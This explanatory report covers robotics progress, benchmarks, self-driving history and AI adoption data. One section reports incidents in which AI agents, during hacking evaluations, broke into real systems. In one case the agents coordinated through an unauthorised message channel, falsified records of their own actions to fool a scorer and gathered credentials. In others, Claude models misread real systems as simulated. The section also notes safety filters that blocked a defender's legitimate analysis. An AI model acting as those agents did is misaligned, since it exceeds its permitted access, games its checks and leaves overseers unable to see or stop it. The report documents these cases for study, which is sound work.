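In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manual tasks that he called the Humanoid Olympics. The tasks included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange, and most would be trivial for an eight-year-old. Understanding AI (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, much faster than Holson had expected.

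However, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company also had to teach each skill separately. An operator repeatedly controlled the robot's arms remotely until there were enough recordings to train a model. Teaching a robot to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful examples and about eight hours of data.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says in its headline that "they beat it in months", which overstates the result, since the robots completed ten of the fifteen tasks, with a 52% success rate. Holson had a better reason to be impressed, because he had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter required a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone.

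In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find an announced solution to any of them.

### Two simulated households

The AI Index from Stanford HAI reports that the best system succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench but only 12.4% of the time on BEHAVIOR-1K. Both benchmarks take place in simulators, but RLBench has a robot arm perform fairly short tasks such as opening a drawer, while BEHAVIOR-1K requires a robot to move around a house and finish longer chores.

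eWeek reported that robots "still fail roughly 88% of household tasks", but the tests took place in a simulator. The failure rate in real homes might be higher, because a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong there, or lower for a robot trained on a particular kitchen.

The two scores may be less contradictory than they look, because small errors add up over a long chore. If a robot completes each step with probability *p*, and every step has to work, it completes a chore of *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. A robot that manages 89.4% of single steps would finish only about 11% of twenty-step chores, which is close to the score on BEHAVIOR-1K. The benchmarks used different systems and tasks, so this doesn't explain the actual scores, but it shows that a robot with the same success rate on every step can do well at short tasks and badly at long ones.

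| Success rate for each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% cuts the number of failures to one-fiftieth. The calculation assumes that a single failure ruins the chore. If a robot that succeeds 95% of the time notices each failure and gets one more attempt, with the same chance of success, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. It then finishes 95% of twenty-step chores instead of 36%.

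Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter more than avoiding them. An AI coding agent can often restore an earlier version of the code and try again. A robot can pick up a towel it has dropped, but it can't undo breaking an egg. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard because the food keeps cooking while the robot corrects its mistake. A robot also has to keep track of what it has already done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model has a memory of up to 15 minutes, which is long enough for frying an egg but too short for a longer task such as painting a room.

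### Why a record sprint says little about useful work

In the summer of 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. A year earlier the fastest robot had needed more than 20 seconds. That is remarkable progress in motors, balance and training. Cars have outrun sprinters for over a century, though, and a machine's speed doesn't show that it can do the other tasks a person can.

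Running suits the way engineers train robots. They have a simulated robot practise a movement an enormous number of times, then copy the result to the real machine. This works when the simulator closely matches reality, and a flat running track is easy to simulate. The head of one robot company told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." Most paid physical work involves objects that move or change when a robot touches them.

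Jim Fan, the director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the result the "blind gymnast" problem, according to the Hindustan Times. The robot performs a practised routine as if blindfolded, and an unexpected kerb or small child can make it fall. More than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

The sprint is slightly more relevant to the fear of robot soldiers, because a soldier needs to run. But the robot ran on a clear track, and a battlefield has plenty of kerbs and other obstacles.

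### Why picking things up is so hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this difference, which became known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People grasp a cup without noticing how much their brains are doing, so they assume that grasping is simple. Karol Hausman, a founder of Physical Intelligence, admits that he too is bad at judging which robot feats are impressive, because a backflip looks harder than picking up a Coke can.

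Evolution explains why people grasp objects easily, but it doesn't fully explain why machines that learn from examples still do it poorly when such machines can write essays. This is largely because the examples of grasping don't exist. Companies trained language models on text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody kept a comparable record of how hard people's fingers press when they pick up an object such as a tomato.

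Robot companies therefore have to make their own data. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people remotely control robots as they do tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. A San Francisco startup called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work. It also offers a free three-hour home cleaning by a cleaner wearing sensors. Later visits cost from $10 an hour, since a home it has already recorded is less useful as data.

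Selling more robots could solve the data shortage. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 200,000 hours of experience daily, compared with the eight hours that Physical Intelligence used for its sock task. But few customers will buy robots that can't yet do much, and the robots can't do much partly because they lack data. Companies may get around this problem by having people operate the robots remotely at first, as some delivery companies already do with workers in low-wage countries.

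Simulated practice can replace only some of this experience, because contact is hard to simulate. A robot can cross a room without changing it, but a bag of crisps bends, slides and crumples when the robot picks it up, in a way that depends on how full the bag is and where the fingers press. A pillow or a glass of water behaves differently. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot learns a grip that works in the simulator but drops the real bag. Flexible cables are also difficult because they twist and sag as the robot moves them. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug in such cables with 99% reliability, but those robots work with one product in one factory.

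A skill that works in one place may fail in another. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI visited, a robot from the company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from the shelf to a chute, and staff had to train it for five minutes on every new product. A warehouse that adds ten products a week can spare 50 minutes. In a home with a thousand different objects, the same training would take more than 80 hours, and the family's new purchases would require more. Pete Florence, the head of the robotics company Generalist, gives the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip. It is unclear whether current robots could then manage a backpack with buckles.

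Touch is another weakness, though perhaps a less serious one than researchers thought. People can find a grain of sand with their fingertips, and Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says no robot hand is as sensitive. But Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key without any sense of force, so cameras can evidently replace touch in some tasks. Cameras help less inside a PC case or under a sink, where the robot's own hand may block the view.

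Finally, robots overheat and their parts wear out. A year or two ago the G1, a common humanoid made by Unitree, could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for half an hour or more. It can now work for five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A robot that bent its elbow every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about 18 months.

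Some faults also appear only after long use. A few robots made by Agility Robotics began to collapse when they crouched, though they worked normally once they stood up again. Over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had flexed until crouching disconnected a cable. Better AI might have helped the engineers find the cause, but it couldn't have shown them a fault that hadn't developed yet. A company can also send a software fix to every customer the same night, whereas somebody has to open up each robot to replace a board.

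### What happened to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent for robot makers who promise rapid progress. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. The next year Ford announced plans to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The president of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

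A decade later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis in 11 cities. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the same areas. But nobody can buy a fully self-driving car, and most people can't yet hail one where they live.

Impressive demonstrations misled people because they seldom include rare situations. Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. It has a 99% chance of getting through a 100-mile demonstration without trouble, but a fleet that drives a million miles a day will meet the problem about 100 times a day. Engineers have to find and fix thousands of such problems, and each takes more driving to discover than the last. Companies also have to buy and maintain the cars and satisfy local authorities.

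The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. The comparison has limits. A household robot that makes a mistake usually breaks a cup instead of killing a pedestrian, so companies may be able to release it earlier and let it learn from its failures. But it also has to work in rooms that lack the lanes, signs and rules that guide driving.

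Forecasters were right that self-driving cars would arrive in some form, but far too optimistic about how soon they would spread. Anyone who concluded in 2021 that the cars would never work was also mistaken. This history is a reason to distrust both the dates robotics companies give and claims that their robots will never work.

### Is the gap closing?

Robots now need much less training to learn new tasks. At a trade show in March 2026, the startup Generalist impressed roboticists with a robot that put a phone into its box and took it out again. The company said it had only a few days to prepare and hadn't trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Not long ago, a change in lighting could ruin such a demonstration. In August, Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Another startup, Skild AI, soon claimed that one video was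 enough for tasks of up to ten minutes.

If these claims hold up, they considerably weaken the argument from scarce data, since one example is far fewer than the 176 for the sock. But the companies made the claims themselves, and a robot that completes a new task once may still fail it half the time. A short demonstration can't establish that a robot will work reliably over thousands of repetitions.

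General AI models have also begun to control robots without special training. The Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. Painting leaves room for mistakes, because a misplaced brushstroke doesn't break anything.

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested this ability more systematically on earlier models. They gave language models from several companies control of simulated and real robots. In one test, a model had to move a simulated arm around a kitchen to follow instructions such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, it saw images of the scene and chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many models completed none. No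 model ever got a simulated Unitree humanoid up off the floor.

The models did much better when they could give instructions to a separate program already trained to move the robot. Even then, the pair did worse overall than the program on its own. Earlier models kept the program from doing most of what it could do, while the best current ones closed most of the gap between the pair and the program, and the strongest helped with tasks the program couldn't do alone. Berman and colleagues' overall score, which averages most of the robots and tasks, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Mythos Preview.

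Speed remains a serious problem for direct control. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models could produce only one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the model produced each command, which isn't possible with a real robot falling over. Working without the pause would require models about 200 to 400 times faster. For now, a fast program trained for movement has to control the body, while the language model chooses what to do next.

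The most ambitious forecasts rely on that division of labour. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once robots can reliably perform short dexterous tasks, existing AI will be able to chain them into complicated jobs. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Such a robot would be far more relevant to the fear of a takeover than any sprinting robot, because people would lose some control over how many robots exist.

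His argument depends mostly on the word "reliably". A robot that follows a perfect plan and gets each step right 95% of the time still fails most twenty-step jobs, and assembling a robot takes many more steps than that. Understanding AI also doubts that planning separates so neatly from doing, since people often change their plans when they discover something halfway through a task. In February, robots couldn't yet build an IKEA shelf without a person to drive the screws.

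Humanoid robot prices are falling quickly. The average Unitree humanoid cost 593,400 yuan in 2023 and 166,400 yuan in 2025, a drop of 72%. Righetti's laboratory paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. But the robot itself has historically made up well under half the cost of putting it to work, because the customer also pays for setup, training and repairs. If the robot accounts for 40% of the total, a 72% cut in its price lowers the total by only 29%.

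Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with decades of experience, is the best-known doubter. He wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology reach a working robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration, because engineers need that long to learn how it fails. By his rule, the skills that Physical Intelligence demonstrated at the end of 2025 would mostly reach customers after 2035. Brooks based the rule on older methods, and DYNA's work with towels may already be an exception. But his reason is still sound, because a robot working alone has to deal with failures that nobody saw in the lab.

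Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take many years and perhaps decades. The evidence partly supports each side's forecast. Robots are rapidly getting better at learning new skills, helped by the same methods as language models, but there is much less evidence that their reliability and durability are improving as fast. A company could teach a robot to load any dishwasher by next year, then spend five more years finding out why its wrist fails after less than a year of use.

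### Why no single scale compares software with robots

Nobody can properly measure how many years robots are behind software. METR's scale is based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, which works reasonably well for programming but much less well for physical work. Turning a key takes a person two seconds but is very hard for a robot, while moving goods around a warehouse takes a person all day and is already routine for robots.

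How long a robot runs is different from how long its task is. METR points out that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. By that standard, DYNA's 24-hour run was a robot doing a very short task 850 times, so it can't be compared with an agent that spends a day tracking down one fault in a program.

METR also found similar exponential trends for AI systems in fields outside its usual software tasks, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A long horizon in one field therefore doesn't guarantee one in another. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter but the same doubling time would be between six and seven doublings behind, which is a little over two years at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven. The calculation would apply to robotics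 only if the time humans take measured the difficulty of physical tasks and robots improved at a similar rate, and there is little evidence for either.

Robots are also expensive to test. A company can ask a language model the same question a thousand times for a few dollars, but a person has to put objects back in place after each attempt by a robot. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* therefore recommends tournaments, in which evaluators compare robot models in pairs and give each one a rating like a chess player's. One of these tournaments, RoboArena, has already had trouble with cheating. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate pairs of models but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

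Even an honest tournament only measures how well robot models perform relative to each other. The top model has beaten the others, but it may still be unable to clean a kitchen. Similarly, a chess rating predicts who is likely to win, but all the players in a club can have respectable ratings relative to each other without any of them playing well.

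## Incidents in which machines acted outside human control

Reports of incidents involving AI agents and robots can show that something happens and suggest why, but they can't show how common it is. The same is true of the case reports that doctors publish on single patients with unusual illnesses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company didn't know who the attacker was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

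The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into practice software. They were told that they could use only one specified weakness in each target and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other, so the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

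Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

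The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the program that scored their test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without using the approved method of breaking in. But some had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

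METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. An early report in Fortune (2026) had said that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began took part. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

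Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. In the cases METR saw, whenever the agents gave a reason, they said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. That motive is less sinister, but the same technique could also mislead people who rely on those records.

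According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and cut off the agents' access by 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped because their runs all ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers instead.

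OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when an alert led it to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. The next day, nine days after the first break-in, it linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident and began shutting the test down. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and had to rebuild the cluster.

OpenAI had plenty of warning before the breach. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity by the end of that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test, but they advised that it could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software store, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as a failure to act on the signs, and OpenAI largely agrees. The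 company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be too optimistic because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

This was a loss of control, though far from a takeover. The agents broke their instructions. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time but, like Wiener's operator, couldn't act promptly because it didn't know what the agents were doing or that it needed to stop them. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the incident falls somewhere between "deviation" and "bounded", since it caused modest harm but required a substantial clean-up.

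### Four breaches by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told each model to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It had also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

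| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the incident about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | None of its four runs stopped after recognising that the company was real |
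| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | The public software repository removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion, so it might never have been discovered if Anthropic hadn't looked.

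In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

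Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The reasoning was convincing enough that one of the company's new monitoring programs, when tested on the transcript, also treated the environment as simulated.

In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack by itself, though it cautioned against drawing conclusions from three cases. When researchers later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Its decision to stop may therefore have been luck rather than a sign of progress.

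Later models seem better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet.

Claude had less clear instructions to disobey than OpenAI's agents did, because Anthropic had ordered it to attack something and never specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, hid evidence or pursued anything beyond the exercise. Human oversight was no better, however, as the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and nobody knew that anything needed to be stopped.

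### Robots that killed, fell and flailed

Robots have killed people in factories. In 1979, a robot arm at a Ford casting plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. His family successfully sued the manufacturer over missing safety measures. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany grabbed a contractor who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate. Volkswagen initially blamed human error. Both robots were making movements that engineers had programmed when a person was in their way.

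These deaths are far worse than the theft of computer code, but they are weaker support for the fear of a takeover, because a machine that kills somebody while following its program hasn't escaped its operators' control in the way a takeover would require. The remedy is a fence, a sensor or a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the gate.

A malfunctioning humanoid can look much more rebellious than a factory arm. In July 2025 Cix Liv, who runs a robot-fighting company called REK, posted a video of a Unitree humanoid thrashing while it hung from a stand. He explained that his team had started the robot's full-body movement program while its feet were off the ground. The thrashing was evidently the program's attempt to balance the robot, so the mistake was human. A few months later the Russian humanoid AIdol walked onto a stage in Moscow, waved and fell on its face. Its makers blamed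 calibration.

Teleoperation can also cause confusion about whether a robot is acting on its own. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus humanoid knocked over some water bottles, lifted both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had taken off a headset without first disconnecting from the robot, in which case the robot would have been copying a person's movements.

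Driverless cars come closer to acting on their own, since their software decides when to brake and steer. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

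In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and followed a rule to pull over, which makes sense after most collisions. The taxi dragged her about six metres as it moved to the kerb, with nobody on board to stop it. Mythos 5 also misread its situation, but better evidence would probably have stopped the taxi sooner.

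### The chatbots that "invented a language"

In the summer of 2017, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm after they invented a language that humans couldn't understand. The research behind the story was *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a paper on negotiation by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook.

The researchers gave two programs a few books, hats and balls to divide between them. Each program valued the objects differently and couldn't see the other's values. The programs first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then practised against each other and earned points for good deals. When both programs kept learning during practice, their messages drifted from normal English into repetitive strings of words. The scoring did not reward readable sentences.

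Facebook wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so the researchers stopped one of the two programs from learning, which kept the other's English closer to normal. News coverage called this change a "shutdown". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage clickbait and pointed out that people change the settings of an experiment all the time.

The programs had done what the researchers asked, but not in a useful way, and they had no access to anything outside the game. The story would have been a better description of events in 2026, when OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised communication channel. Their messages were long strings of capitals and underscores that are hard for outsiders to read. Readers commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure compared the incident to the plots of *Terminator 2* and *Terminator 3*.

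### Warning shot or failed test?

| Case | Did it act against instructions? | Could people promptly stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Yes | No, because OpenAI didn't know |
| Claude models, 2026 | Unclear, since their orders set no limits on where to search | No, because Anthropic didn't know |
| Factory robots, 1979 and 2015 | No | Not in time |
| Uber's car, 2018 | No | Yes, if the safety driver had been watching |
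| Cruise's taxi, 2023 | No | Not in time |
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | No | Yes |

None of these cases was a takeover, and only the first clearly meets both parts of the definition of loss of control. People disagree about whether the first two were an early form of takeover.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". To a limited extent, the agents met all three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report* sets for software to escape control. They could get around their isolation, they tended to continue after recognising that they shouldn't, and OpenAI had given them access to a service with a route to the internet. They also worked as a group. METR found that some agents that were unlikely to pass their own task agreed to risky experiments that might ruin it, so that the others could learn from the results.

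Others can reasonably see these incidents as badly run tests. The companies had ordered their systems to hack, removed the safeguards and set tasks that had no solution. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could cut its systems' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. Both companies eventually shut everything down, and the victims could repair the damage.

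This explains well why the incidents happened, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI discovered the attack only after its agents had got into its own systems, so "contained" overstates how well the attack was controlled. Companies will also run their next, more capable models in a laboratory first, probably with the safeguards off again, because they need to know what the models can do. The 100-fold reduction is more reassuring because customers seldom ask a chatbot to break into software, although they use chatbots far more often than researchers run such tests.

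The incidents support Wiener's and Bostrom's fears more than Čapek's. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom predicted for systems with almost any goal. Their underlying goal was still to pass a test, and nobody has found evidence that they wanted power over people or planned to survive the end of their runs. But they had stopped paying attention to their operators' rules, which is dangerous even without such aims.

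### What companies disclose, and why nobody has a rate

Almost everything known about the agents' behaviour comes from the companies' own records. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigation did not cover the message boards of May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder lists that last question among the things METR thinks such investigations should establish. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

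The transcripts were so long that METR relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR noticed the model making mistakes and interpreting the agents' behavior too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

Outside reviewers' access varies by project. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of part of its risk report but redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did redact most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared two weeks later. Anthropic has promised METR wide access for a separate investigation of the four breaches.

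Companies that run robots also control what outsiders learn. Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

These problems carry over into public databases of incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs one that uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic said the misconfiguration was only part of the explanation.

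The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. That is correct, but the lack of disclosures from other companies doesn't rule one out. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for them, and a company that hasn't searched will have nothing to report.

Calculating a rate also requires a count of runs, which Anthropic, unusually, has published. Its first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how the company then found the January case. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, so the total is seven affected runs, or about one in 69 million.

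The second figure is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, although Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, and many of those runs probably had no internet access. The most important rate would be how often Claude attacks a real system when it has been told to hack and has an open connection, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs that met both conditions.

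OpenAI's figures are even harder to turn into a rate because the failures weren't independent. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents it launched attacked Hugging Face, and most joined because other agents had already started. If no agent had read the first one's request for help, the number might have been zero.

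## Records of adaptation: adoption, jobs and law

Adoption records usually include a total, which incident reports lack, because somebody has counted the users or surveyed a representative sample of firms. Together with data on jobs and the dates of laws, they allow a rough test of the claim that technology improves faster than people can adapt. In each area, we can find when the change and the response happened and ask who bore the risk in between.

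### A billion users and a fifth of firms

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by early autumn 2026. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists these figures, which come from OpenAI. The growth looks more linear than exponential. ChatGPT gained about 30 million weekly users a month over the first 23 months and about 35 million a month over the next year, so its doubling time lengthened from about eight months to about twenty.

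PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months behind OpenAI's projection, after a backlash against GPT-5 and more competition. Still, the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in three years, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took between five and eight.

Anyone can open a chatbot without asking permission, but a firm usually has to approve a system, pay for it and decide who may use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a regular, nationally representative survey in which 17% to 20% of American businesses reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share at about 18% in November and 22% by July. At that rate, half of American firms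 would be using AI in early 2031.

Firms also predicted their own adoption rather well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper (2026), reports that firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched this. If AI were spreading through firms faster than managers could follow, their forecasts should be worse, though a correct average can hide many firms that guessed wrong.

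Until November 2025 the Census asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Census then began asking about any business function, which also covers a firm that uses AI only to answer customers, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording had a bigger effect than a year of growth, so a chart that combines the two series shows a rush to adopt AI in autumn 2025 that mostly didn't happen.

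The apparent stall in AI adoption in 2025 was either brief or a quirk of the surveys. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. But Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports 41% for November from a different survey, with the strongest growth in the most recent quarter. The Census share has also risen since.

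Payment records show how little many adopters use AI. Ramp, which tracks the spending of more than 85,000 American businesses, found that 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026. The median business spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200 (Inc. Russia, 2026). Ramp's economist estimates that roughly 1% of these businesses account for 80% of what the group pays OpenAI and Anthropic.

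| Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | July 2026 | 22% |
| American firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individual Americans, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp's business customers, paid AI only | October 2026 | 57% |
| Small firms in a Goldman Sachs alumni survey | August 2026 | 86% |

The last row comes from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), which reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's own training programme. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and about 74% of those using it had no formal policy on how employees could use it. This lack of preparation is more striking because the graduates are probably keener on new tools than most business owners.

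These firms have clearly adopted AI faster than they have adapted to it, but the danger depends on how they use it. An accountant whose staff paste clients' tax returns into a chatbot needs a policy, and her clients are exposed until she writes it, while a café owner who only asks for help with a menu hardly needs one. The low rate of full integration, however, may protect customers, because a firm that still checks AI's work can catch its mistakes.

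### Which robots are putting on shows?

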